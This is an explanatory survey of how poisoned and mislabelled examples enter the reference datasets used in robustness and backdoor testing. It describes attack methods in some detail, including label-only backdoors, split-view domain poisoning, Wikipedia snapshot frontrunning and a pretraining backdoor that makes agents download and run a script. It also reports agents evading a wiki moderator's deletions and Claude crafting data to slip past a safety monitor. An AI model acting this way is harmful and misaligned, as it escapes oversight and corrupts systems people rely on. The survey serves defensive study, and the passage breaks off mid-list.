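# Poisoned and mislabelled examples in the clean reference datasets used to test adversarial robustness

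## Clean reference data and its uses in robustness testing

A clean reference set is a collection of labelled examples that researchers or engineers take to be correct and free of tampering, and use as a standard when they test or defend a machine-learning model. Some papers call it a "base set". Tests of adversarial robustness measure how well a model holds up when somebody is trying to make it fail. These tests depend on clean reference sets at several points, and so do many of the defences being tested.

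Two kinds of bad example can get into a reference set. A mislabelled example has the wrong label because of an honest mistake, as when an annotator hits the wrong key and labels a photograph of a stop sign as a warning sign. A poisoned example is one that somebody has altered, relabelled or planted to change how a model behaves. Contamination here means the presence of either kind, though in machine learning the word also commonly refers to test questions leaking into training data. The purity of a set is the share of its examples that are neither mislabelled nor poisoned, so a set of 200 images with one of each has a purity of 99%.

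### Classifiers, evasion attacks and backdoors

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph, it computes a probability for every class and picks the most probable one. To build a classifier, engineers collect a training set of images that people have already labelled, then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They keep a separate test set of labelled images out of training so that they can check the model on images it wasn't fitted to.

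In *BadNets*, one of the first papers on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to find road signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They used a public collection of 8,612 American images.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides attacks on such models by when they happen. In an evasion attack, nobody has tampered with the training, and the attacker changes an input after the model has gone into use. Given an image x with true class y, the attacker looks for a similar image x′ that the classifier f gets wrong, so that f(x′) ≠ y. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this to a real stop sign with black and white stickers. They searched for a sticker pattern using photographs from many distances and angles, so that it would keep working as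 a car approached. The classifier then gave the class they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial products. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

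In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training set inserts or modifies examples there. Gu and his co-authors added photographs of stop signs to the training data after pasting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign and labelling it as a speed-limit sign. The trained model contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned images. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

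A sticker on a sign causes the error in both experiments, but the attackers need different capabilities. Eykholt's team had to compute a pattern that exploited weaknesses already present in the network. An attacker who has poisoned the training data can choose almost any trigger, because training teaches the network to associate the trigger with the wrong answer. But as NIST notes, a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the inputs that the finished model receives.

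The yellow-square attack is a dirty-label attack because the picture of a stop sign ends up with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the label is still correct and the attacker makes only subtle changes to the content, which are much harder for a human checker to notice. For both types, the poisoning rate is the fraction of examples in the dataset that are poisoned.

### Three scores

Take a test set of n images, where image xᵢ has the recorded label yᵢ. Researchers mostly report some combination of these scores:

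- **Clean accuracy** = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ n.
- **Robust accuracy** = (number of images with f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) ÷ n, where A is an evasion attack that alters each image within limits the tester has set.
- **Attack success rate**, for a backdoor with target class t = (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t and f(T(xᵢ)) = t) ÷ (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t), where T adds the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses clean accuracy and attack success rate as probabilities over the test set, which is nearly equivalent. The restriction to images outside the target class follows *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022).

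Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs: 400 stop signs, 400 speed-limit signs and 200 warning signs. The model classifies 900 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The tester then runs an evasion attack on all 1,000, and the model classifies 350 correctly, a robust accuracy of 35%. A stronger attack might lower this figure, so testing with a weak attack can overstate the model's robustness. Finally, the tester pastes the yellow square onto the 600 stop and warning signs, and the model classifies 540 of them as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate is 540 ÷ 600, or 90%.

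That last calculation must exclude the speed-limit signs. A model with no backdoor might correctly classify 360 of the 400 as speed-limit signs, with or without the sticker, and counting them would give it an attack success rate of at least 36%.

None of these numbers means much alone. A model with 90% clean accuracy may still have the backdoor just described, and testing it on ordinary photographs won't reveal this because none of them contains the trigger. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because a model wrecked by a defence no longer responds to the trigger. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that an early version of its code recorded successful backdoor removals for models that the defence had reduced to 10% clean accuracy, which is what guessing gets on a ten-class task.

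The recorded label yᵢ enters all three formulas. The true class of the sign enters none of them, except through what somebody wrote down.

### Four jobs for a reference set

The most familiar use of clean reference data is as a labelled test set for judging whether a model is accurate enough. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed figure. If the test set contains wrong labels, some correct answers count as errors and some errors count as correct. If it contains stickered stop signs that an attacker has labelled as speed-limit signs, a backdoor that makes the model misread those signs raises its measured accuracy.

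A reference set can also be used for **calibration**. Most detectors of poisoned data give each image a suspicion score, but the scores have no natural cut-off. The defender therefore runs the detector on images known to be clean and sets the alarm threshold just above their scores, perhaps at a level that only 1% of clean images should exceed. If some of these reference images are actually poisoned, their high scores raise the threshold, and the detector misses other poisoned images that score below it.

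Bad reference data harms **repair** most directly. A defender who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on trusted images in the hope of overwriting the association between trigger and target class. If the trusted images include stickered signs with the attacker's label, fine-tuning would strengthen that association instead. Zeng and colleagues made one repair method fail with poisoned images that made up less than 1% of its reference set.

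The last use of clean reference data is **comparison**, in which the defender looks for training examples that seem abnormal next to trusted examples of the same class. Suppose a few of the trusted "speed-limit signs" are really stop signs with yellow squares. A poisoned training image of the same kind then has close matches in the reference set and looks ordinary. Accidental labelling errors also do harm, because a stop sign mislabelled as a warning sign in the reference set widens the range of images that pass for normal warning signs.

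One set often serves more than one of these purposes. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses the same clean images, 30 per class by default, both for comparison and to set the alarm threshold. This reduces the number of clean images needed, but a single bad image can then distort both the comparison and the threshold.

### The same assumption in the laboratory and outside it

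The papers mostly assume that the defender has a clean dataset. In *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) grant the defender a clean holdout set under every threat model they consider, for measuring clean accuracy and spotting anomalies, and call this "a standard assumption in the literature". They also call access to clean training data unrealistic when models circulate among large numbers of users, and suggest using fresh samples of the same kind of data instead. The two positions are compatible, but the defender still needs a source of fresh samples and someone to confirm that they are clean.

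Researchers usually assume that the defender has only a small amount of clean data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a defence that starts from ten clean images per class. The defender in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) has 250 clean examples in all, on the grounds that trusted people could produce or filter that many by hand, a justification that would also fit many other papers. Xu and colleagues give their defender 5% of the training set, which they describe as the standard amount. For CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, that is 2,500 images. Whether hand-filtering works depends on the attack, but the assumption is at least plausible for an organisation with a trusted source of data. Zeng and colleagues point to a harder and increasingly common case, in which all the data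 comes from the internet or outside vendors.

In a laboratory study the difficulty disappears, because the researcher is also the attacker. A typical experiment starts from a public dataset. The researcher picks some of the images, adds the trigger, changes the labels if the attack calls for it, and keeps a list of which images these were. Everything off the list is free of deliberate poison by construction, and drawing a reference set from it takes a line of code. (It may still include labelling mistakes from the original dataset, which the list does not cover.)

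In practice, a defender has no list of the poisoned examples. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, which is typical, the defender does not know whether the data has been poisoned, how much of it is poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets, but has a small set of examples that are definitely clean. *SAGE* (2026) likewise describes a defender who cannot tell how many examples are poisoned, or which, but who has a small verified subset.

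Picking examples at random from the suspect data does not guarantee a clean reference set. If the poisoning rate is ρ, the probability that m random examples are all unpoisoned is about (1 − ρ)ᵐ. For 300 examples (30 for each of ten classes), this is about 5% when ρ is 1%, and about one in five million when ρ is 5%. Both rates are common in poisoning experiments.

A researcher's knowledge of the attack can also affect an experiment by accident. Xu and colleagues found that their code had used the same random draw twice, once to choose which images the attacker would poison and once to choose the defender's clean data. The defender was therefore repairing the model with exactly the images whose labels the attacker had flipped, now correctly labelled. No real defender could assemble such a set without already knowing which images were poisoned. When the researchers gave the defender an independent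 draw and reran the experiments, successful removals in their main image experiments fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For one variant of pruning, a method that removes parts of the network, they fell from 18 of 32 to none. Both reference sets were clean, but the choice of the first depended on which images had been poisoned, so a study can meet the clean-data assumption and still make a defence look better than it is.

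Measuring attack success rate requires the trigger. A researcher has it, but a defender who has never seen it can measure clean accuracy and, by staging evasion attacks, robust accuracy, but not how often the trigger works. Some published settings still depend on attack success rate. For example, a widely used benchmark uses attack success on the test set to decide how heavily one pruning defence should prune. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow, the defence reduced the accuracy of a model with essentially no poison in its training data by 6.44 percentage points instead of 2.49.

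A few recent papers drop the assumption that clean reference data is available and start from what a defender actually has. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the defender has the training images and their labels, but no clean subset, trusted test data or sign that an attack took place. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) proposes a defence that works during training without clean reference data, a setting it describes as the most practical but exceptionally difficult.

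## What makes a dataset clean or contaminated

Someone who calls a dataset clean may mean that its labels are correct, that nobody has tampered with it, that it resembles the data the model will receive in use, or that a model trained on it behaves well. A dataset can have any one of these properties and lack another.

### Four definitions

Write the dataset as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each made up of an image and its recorded label.

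- **Correct labels.** For every i, yᵢ is the true class of xᵢ.
- **No tampering.** Nobody has altered, relabelled or planted an example in order to change how a model behaves.
- **Intended distribution.** The pairs are a fair sample from P(x, y), the mix of images and true classes that the model will face in use.
- **Harmless in training.** A model trained on the set by a stated procedure shows no more unwanted behaviour, on stated tests, than a comparable model trained on trusted data.

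A checker can judge whether labels are correct one example at a time, at least when the picture is clear. Whether an example has been tampered with depends on its history, which the pixels may not reveal. A match to the intended distribution can only be judged for the whole set, since a single photograph of a stop sign at night doesn't show whether the set contains too many or too few of them. Harmlessness depends on the training algorithm and on which behaviours the tester looks for, as well as on the data.

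The last definition needs the comparison with a trusted model because even a good classifier makes mistakes that look like an attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 with no flipped labels still classified 6.1% of dogs carrying a trigger as cats, because it sometimes confuses the two animals. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%. A tester who required an error rate of zero would reject the clean dataset in both cases.

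Purity combines the first two definitions and ignores the others, and it gives every bad example the same weight.

### Kinds of contamination, and two things that resemble it

The main problems fail the definitions in different combinations:

| Problem | Road-sign example | Labels correct? | Untampered? | Images as intended? | Harmless in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label error | An annotator hits the wrong key for a stop sign | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, if errors are few and scattered |
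| Dirty-label poisoning | A stop sign with a pasted yellow square and the label "speed limit" | No | No | No | No, if the attack works |
| Clean-label poisoning | A speed-limit sign with a faint added pattern and its correct label | Yes | No | Almost | No, if the attack works |
| Label-only poisoning | An untouched photograph of a stop sign with a deliberately wrong label | No | No | Yes | Depends on which photographs |
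| Distribution shift | Only daylight photographs, for a car that also drives at night | Yes | Yes | No | May fail at night |

Authors classify these attacks slightly differently. Zeng and colleagues sort them by whether the attacker changes the label, the content of the image (its "features"), or both. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "dirty-label" for attacks that add a trigger to an image and also change its label. A broader definition of "dirty-label" covers any poisoned example whose label no longer fits, which makes label-only poisoning a special case. Label-only poisoning deserves a separate row because a search for altered images will never find it.

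The column on images covers only half of the third definition. The distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each kind of image appears, and P(y | x), how likely each class is given the image. Daylight-only photography distorts only P(x), while label-only poisoning distorts only P(y | x). Zeng and colleagues base their method for finding clean data on the claim that existing poisoning attacks inevitably shift the distribution. That claim is plausible for image-label pairs, but a defender who compares only the images with trusted images would see no shift in a label-only attack.

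Distribution shift doesn't count as contamination, though it can make a reference set just as unusable. A threshold calibrated on daylight photographs may flag every ordinary photograph taken at night.

"Contamination" also commonly means the leakage of test examples into training data, which is a separate problem from poisoning and mislabelling. For example, an engineer might accidentally copy 500 test photographs into the training set. Every label may be correct, nobody has tampered with anything, and the photographs are the kind the model will face. Each dataset could be clean by itself, but the overlap inflates the test score because the model can memorise the answers during training. Removing the duplicates fixes the leakage but doesn't remove poisoned examples.

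How much each definition matters depends on what the dataset is for. A test set needs correct labels and examples from the intended distribution. Its effect in training is irrelevant because nobody trains on it. A set for repairing a backdoored model must above all be harmless to train on, though a few accidental errors may be tolerable. A set for calibrating a detector needs images typical of clean data, and a mislabelled image does little damage if the detector doesn't use labels.

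### Images without one right answer

The first definition assumes that every image has a true class. Suppose a photograph shows a stop sign almost covered in snow. The photographer knows it is a stop sign, but no annotator could tell from the picture, so the label "stop sign" is correct but not justified by the image. If a photograph instead shows a stop sign and a speed-limit sign side by side, and the form allows only one label, two annotators can disagree and both be right.

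Removing such pictures makes the set worse by the third definition, because cars do encounter snow-covered signs. A model tested only on clear photographs will probably look more accurate, and perhaps more robust, than it is on the road. Keeping the pictures and recording several acceptable labels would avoid this, but it would require a more complicated scoring rule. Either choice is defensible, but two organisations that choose differently will report different purities for the same photographs.

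### Correct labels on poisoned images

*Narcissus* (2022) presents a clean-label backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images of the target class. The attack worked with 0.05% or less of the training data altered. In a set of 50,000 images, 0.05% is 25 images, which leaves 99.95% of the set unaltered.

Clean-label backdoors are hard to build because a model can learn the class of a correctly labelled image from its ordinary content, such as a speed-limit sign, and ignore any trigger an attacker adds. Xiang and colleagues recount that early attackers had little success putting a fixed trigger on images of the target class. They then distorted the images so that the sign was hard to recognise, which made the model rely more on the trigger. *Narcissus* instead optimises the trigger against a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model. It needs only representative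 examples of the target class, whereas earlier attacks used the whole training set, yet its success rate was 30 to 64 times theirs.

A dataset with 25 slightly altered images in 50,000 fully meets the first definition and almost meets the third. Checking every label by hand wouldn't help much either. When Zeng and colleagues had people look for this kind of poison, the examples they selected were about as clean as randomly chosen ones. Training on the dataset produces the unwanted behaviour, but ordinary accuracy tests won't show it.

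In principle, a defender could compare each image with the original photograph, if one exists. Xiang and colleagues study organisations that use an image generator to expand a small collection of photographs. They show that an attacker can insert the trigger partway through the generation of each image, so an unaltered version never exists. Calling such an image "unaltered" has to mean that nobody interfered with the process that made it, which is much harder to check.

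### Triggers that occur naturally

A trigger can be something in the photographed scene rather than a digital edit. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues list "semantic" triggers, which are natural attributes or accessories such as glasses. Physical objects like sunglasses and T-shirts can work well, though their effect varies with placement, viewpoint and image quality. An attacker could photograph somebody wearing a particular pair of glasses and file the unedited picture under another person's name.

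The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose all the photographs of speed-limit signs come from one town, where the highway department puts a yellow inspection sticker on speed-limit signs and on nothing else. A network trained on them may well learn that a yellow square means "speed limit", as the network of Gu et al. did, and anyone could then make a car misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it. Yet the photographs are genuine and correctly labelled, and if the car will only drive in that town, they even come from the intended distribution.

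If a malicious contributor had instead picked those same photographs out of a larger collection because of the stickers, they would count as poisoned, since somebody planted them to change the model's behaviour. The files would be identical in both cases, so a defender could tell the two datasets apart only by their provenance. A defender who cares about the resulting model should probably want the sticker photographs balanced or removed in either case.

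### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the labels. Researchers had long thought that this required tampered images. In the paper's scenario, an organisation owns its images and pays anonymous workers online to label them. Some of the workers are colluding, and can change labels but not images. The attack is called FLIP, for "Flipping Labels to Inject Poison".

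In their main experiment the attacker wants trucks with a faint pattern of stripes to come out as deer. The dataset is CIFAR-10, and the attacker flips 1,500 of its 50,000 labels, or 3%. The trained model classified 99.8% of striped trucks as deer. Its clean accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 92.4% when no labels were flipped. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* repeats the experiment and reports 99.7%. (Both figures count only trucks. When the attacker wanted the trigger to work on every class, the attack was weaker.)

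None of the training images contains the stripes. The model first meets them after training, and responds as the attacker intended. The attacker arranges this in three steps:

1. Train "expert" models on an ordinary backdoored dataset, in which trucks do carry the stripes and the label "deer", and save the models' weights at many points during training. Nobody else ever sees these models.
2. Go back to the untouched images and give each one an adjustable label, which is a set of probabilities over the ten classes. From a saved point, take one training step with the striped images and another with the untouched images and the adjustable labels. Change the labels so that the second step ends up closer to the first, and repeat from other saved points.
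3. For each image, compare the highest score for a wrong class with the score for the right one. Flip the 1,500 labels where the wrong class leads by most.

The second stage minimises ‖θ′ − φ′‖² ÷ ‖θ′ − θ‖², where θ denotes the saved weights, θ′ the weights after the step on striped images, and φ′ the weights after the step on untouched ones. A value of zero would mean the wrong labels had moved the model exactly as the striped images did. If this held at every step of training, the victim model would end up with the expert's backdoor without being trained on the trigger.

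Randomly chosen flips aren't targeted in this way. If a few trucks are labelled as deer, the thousands of correctly labelled trucks counteract their effect on the model. When Jha and colleagues relabelled 1,500 random images of the source class, the attack succeeded 23.0% of the time. Relabelling all 5,000 training images in the class raised this to 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83%. Losing one class in ten would cause about the same drop, so the model had probably just learned to call trucks deer, whether or not they had stripes.

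It's less clear why particular photographs work so well. The researchers tried flipping the labels of the 1,500 images whose pixels most resemble the trigger, but this gave only 32.0% success, so visual similarity doesn't explain it. The choice does carry over between models, since labels designed for one network gave 98% success on another. The researchers suggest some intrinsic relationship between the flipped images and the trigger, which doesn't explain much.

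With a trigger of three altered pixels, FLIP had only 29.9% success after flipping 1,500 labels. For a small patch in the corners, Jha and colleagues report 99.9%, but the later replication got 32.4% in a single run. The headline figure therefore applies to one trigger and one type of network, not to any dataset with 3% wrong labels.

Purity indicates little about how often an attack will succeed. The set with random flips and the set with chosen flips are both 97% pure, but the attack succeeds 23% of the time on the first and nearly always on the second. Any single flip could be an annotator's honest mistake, and the flips don't all follow the obvious pattern. In the replication, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer", so checking only trucks labelled as deer would miss several hundred. Audits of the whole set can find many of the flips, but they also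 remove some good data.

### Harm that depends on the rest of the data

In work on language models, a training example is usually a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. The unwanted behaviour is often misalignment, which means acting against the developers' intentions or values, for example by giving harmful advice. Developers commonly screen such data one example at a time.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data is good advice, such as preserving research data so that others can reproduce a result. They had removed the few answers that an automated judge flagged as misaligned. After fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers to questions where privacy matters, such as what an app should do with its users' personal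 data, rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. The models had applied advice that was sound in the training examples to situations where it was wrong.

Nobody had poisoned the training data, and each answer was right for its question. The data arguably came from the wrong distribution, since it included no questions about personal privacy, but the same is true of nearly every specialised dataset, because none covers everything a user might ask. Adding good answers to privacy questions reliably helped, while adding general safety examples did not, even at four times the size of the original set. The same 1,000 examples were therefore harmful in one dataset and close to harmless in another.

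Ordinary data can cause misalignment, as can data that researchers write to demonstrate the effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes tests on UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. Removing the rows that a forecasting method had picked out often reduced the misalignment that training caused.

Even when a dataset's examples are false, their content isn't a reliable guide to whether it is contaminated. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model the same false claim. One dataset tells the model to assert the claim, and the other describes a world in which it is true. The first dataset caused more misalignment, although the researchers could see no difference in harmful content. The filters they tried would not have singled it out.

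A deliberate attacker can exploit this gap. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety monitor but still misalign a small research model. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. However, it could practise against the monitor, which a real attacker may not be able to do, and the monitor resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

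*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports the most awkward result for example-by-example checking: poison that does little until clean data is added. In one harmless demonstration, a language model was trained on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user was called Michael, but it did not learn to do so. When 100,000 clean examples of the same task were mixed in, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this behaviour.

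The researchers found a similar effect in a small classifier for handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The researchers then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%.

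This is probably because the poison alone is ambiguous. Every low digit in it has both a patch and the label 7, so the network can learn to predict 7 from either the patch or the shape of the digit. When clean low digits with their correct labels are added, shape no longer predicts 7, but the patch still does. Adding an equal number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which doesn't remove the ambiguity, slightly lowered the rate, to 6.2%.

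"Little effect alone" is only partly true of the image experiment. The patch nearly always turned the digits 0 to 4 into 7s, with or without the clean data, so a tester who tried those digits would have caught the problem. The clean data made the errors spread to other digits. The language experiments used two small models, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. Nobody knows yet how common the effect is in practice, or whether it occurs when a defender repairs a model with a slightly contaminated reference set.

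Even so, it undermines the practice of testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone and accepting the batch if nothing happens. It also undermines the assumption that a purer dataset is always safer. In a version of the German experiment with the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and absent when all of them were. Checking examples one at a time still removes plain mistakes and crude poison, but the defender also has to test a model trained on the full mixture.

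## How wrong and poisoned examples enter outside data

A photograph in an outside dataset has usually gone through several steps before it reaches a reference set, and at most of them nobody checks what came from the step before. Someone puts the photograph on a website, a dataset maintainer records its address and caption, and a program downloads it months or years later. It then passes a filter, and a paid annotator or a model may label it. Finally, a research group draws its reference set from the resulting dataset.

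Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get bad examples into a dataset, and found two ways that need little money or skill.

### Lists of links whose contents change

Many of the largest image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from publishing the images, so users download them from the original websites. The content at an address may have changed since the maintainer collected it, so a user may download something different from what the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an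 attack that exploits this difference.

If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose which ones to exploit. To make a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs, an attacker could search the list for captions about speed limits, buy the expired domains behind them and serve photographs of stop signs. This has the same effect as a dirty-label attack, although the attacker changes the picture rather than the label.

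At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, researchers bought expired domains from ten of them, served no images and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

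They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model that matches images with captions. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong class 60% of the time. Buying the domains with suitable captions for this attack would have cost $1,000 in total, whereas $60 is the price of getting 41,000 images into the dataset.

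Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anybody had actually done this. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request for an image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found nothing malicious, though they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.

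An advertisement that has replaced the original picture is still a bad example, because it keeps the original's caption. Such changes are common and need no attacker. By April 2022, about five months after LAION-400M's release, some 175 million of its images differed measurably from the originals, though many of the changes may have been trivial. Two laboratories that download the same dataset a year apart will have different data, so one laboratory's estimate of how clean the data is may not hold for the other's copy.

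Since the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have added cryptographic hashes, which let a download program detect and reject a changed file. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. PubFig and another face dataset had them, but most download scripts in use did not check them.

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the maintainer collected, but the maintainer may never have looked at it. At the end of 2023, researchers at Stanford found 1,673 references to images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a larger list from 2022. LAION (2024), the organisation behind both lists, published a cleaned version the following August, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that 2,236 links were removed. As far as anyone has reported, nobody planted these links to influence a model, but they had been in a published dataset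 for more than a year before an outside group looked for them.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they call frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes or hours. They developed it for Wikipedia, whose text goes into many language datasets. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the page soon afterwards.

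An attacker can predict that moment. Several copying programs run in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a pace that hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. If t₀ is the published start time of the new snapshot, the copying time of article i is roughly

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article seven hours after the last start, it will probably reach it about seven hours after the next one.

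The researchers estimated from edit histories, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot on average, and that about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. They then looked for the best time to edit, late enough that volunteers might not revert the change before the snapshot but early enough to be included in it. With that timing, false edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles would have got into the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

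Nobody is likely to reach these rates, as the paper acknowledges, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after each reversion. It also uses editing records from 2021 and 2022, when most vandals were people. In June 2026, AI agents made about 13,000 edits in a week to a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Because a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". There is no sign that they were trying to poison training data, but moderators who face that many edits will probably take longer to undo them.

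Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that a five-minute delay would catch 50% of bad edits and a one-day delay would catch 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

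Until recently, researchers mostly described the poison needed to corrupt a language model as a share of its training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so attacks on large models looked impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

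They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document was the opening of an ordinary document followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, counting three repetitions of every setup and extra runs of the two smaller sizes with half or double the usual amount of text.

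The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may be why the extra clean text didn't weaken the attack.

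The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This held as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Anthropic's own summary of the study limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably easier than teaching it a complicated action. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

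In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put models through those later stages. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison was mostly ordinary-looking technical prose, such as a note about a software update. According to this text, the right step when a file path contains the word "anthropic" is to download and run a certain script. An attacker could change that script at any time.

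The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests that contained such a path, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters. Counting one run in 32 attempts as a success is generous, though a deployed agent may well encounter the trigger 32 times. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is 100 million poisoned tokens, while the 250 documents in the other study contained about 420,000. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tested, 0.0005% or half a million tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. So 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, but reliable control of an agent after clean training seems to take far more poison.

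### From a comment box to a training set

An attacker who writes 250 documents still has to get them into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would get that far. They simulated the posting on saved pages, to avoid spamming real websites, and multiplied three probabilities:

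1. **The page has comments.** They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models.
2. **The comment survives extraction.** The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments.
3. **The page passes the filters.** After checks on format, language and quality, 5.5% of the remaining pages were left.

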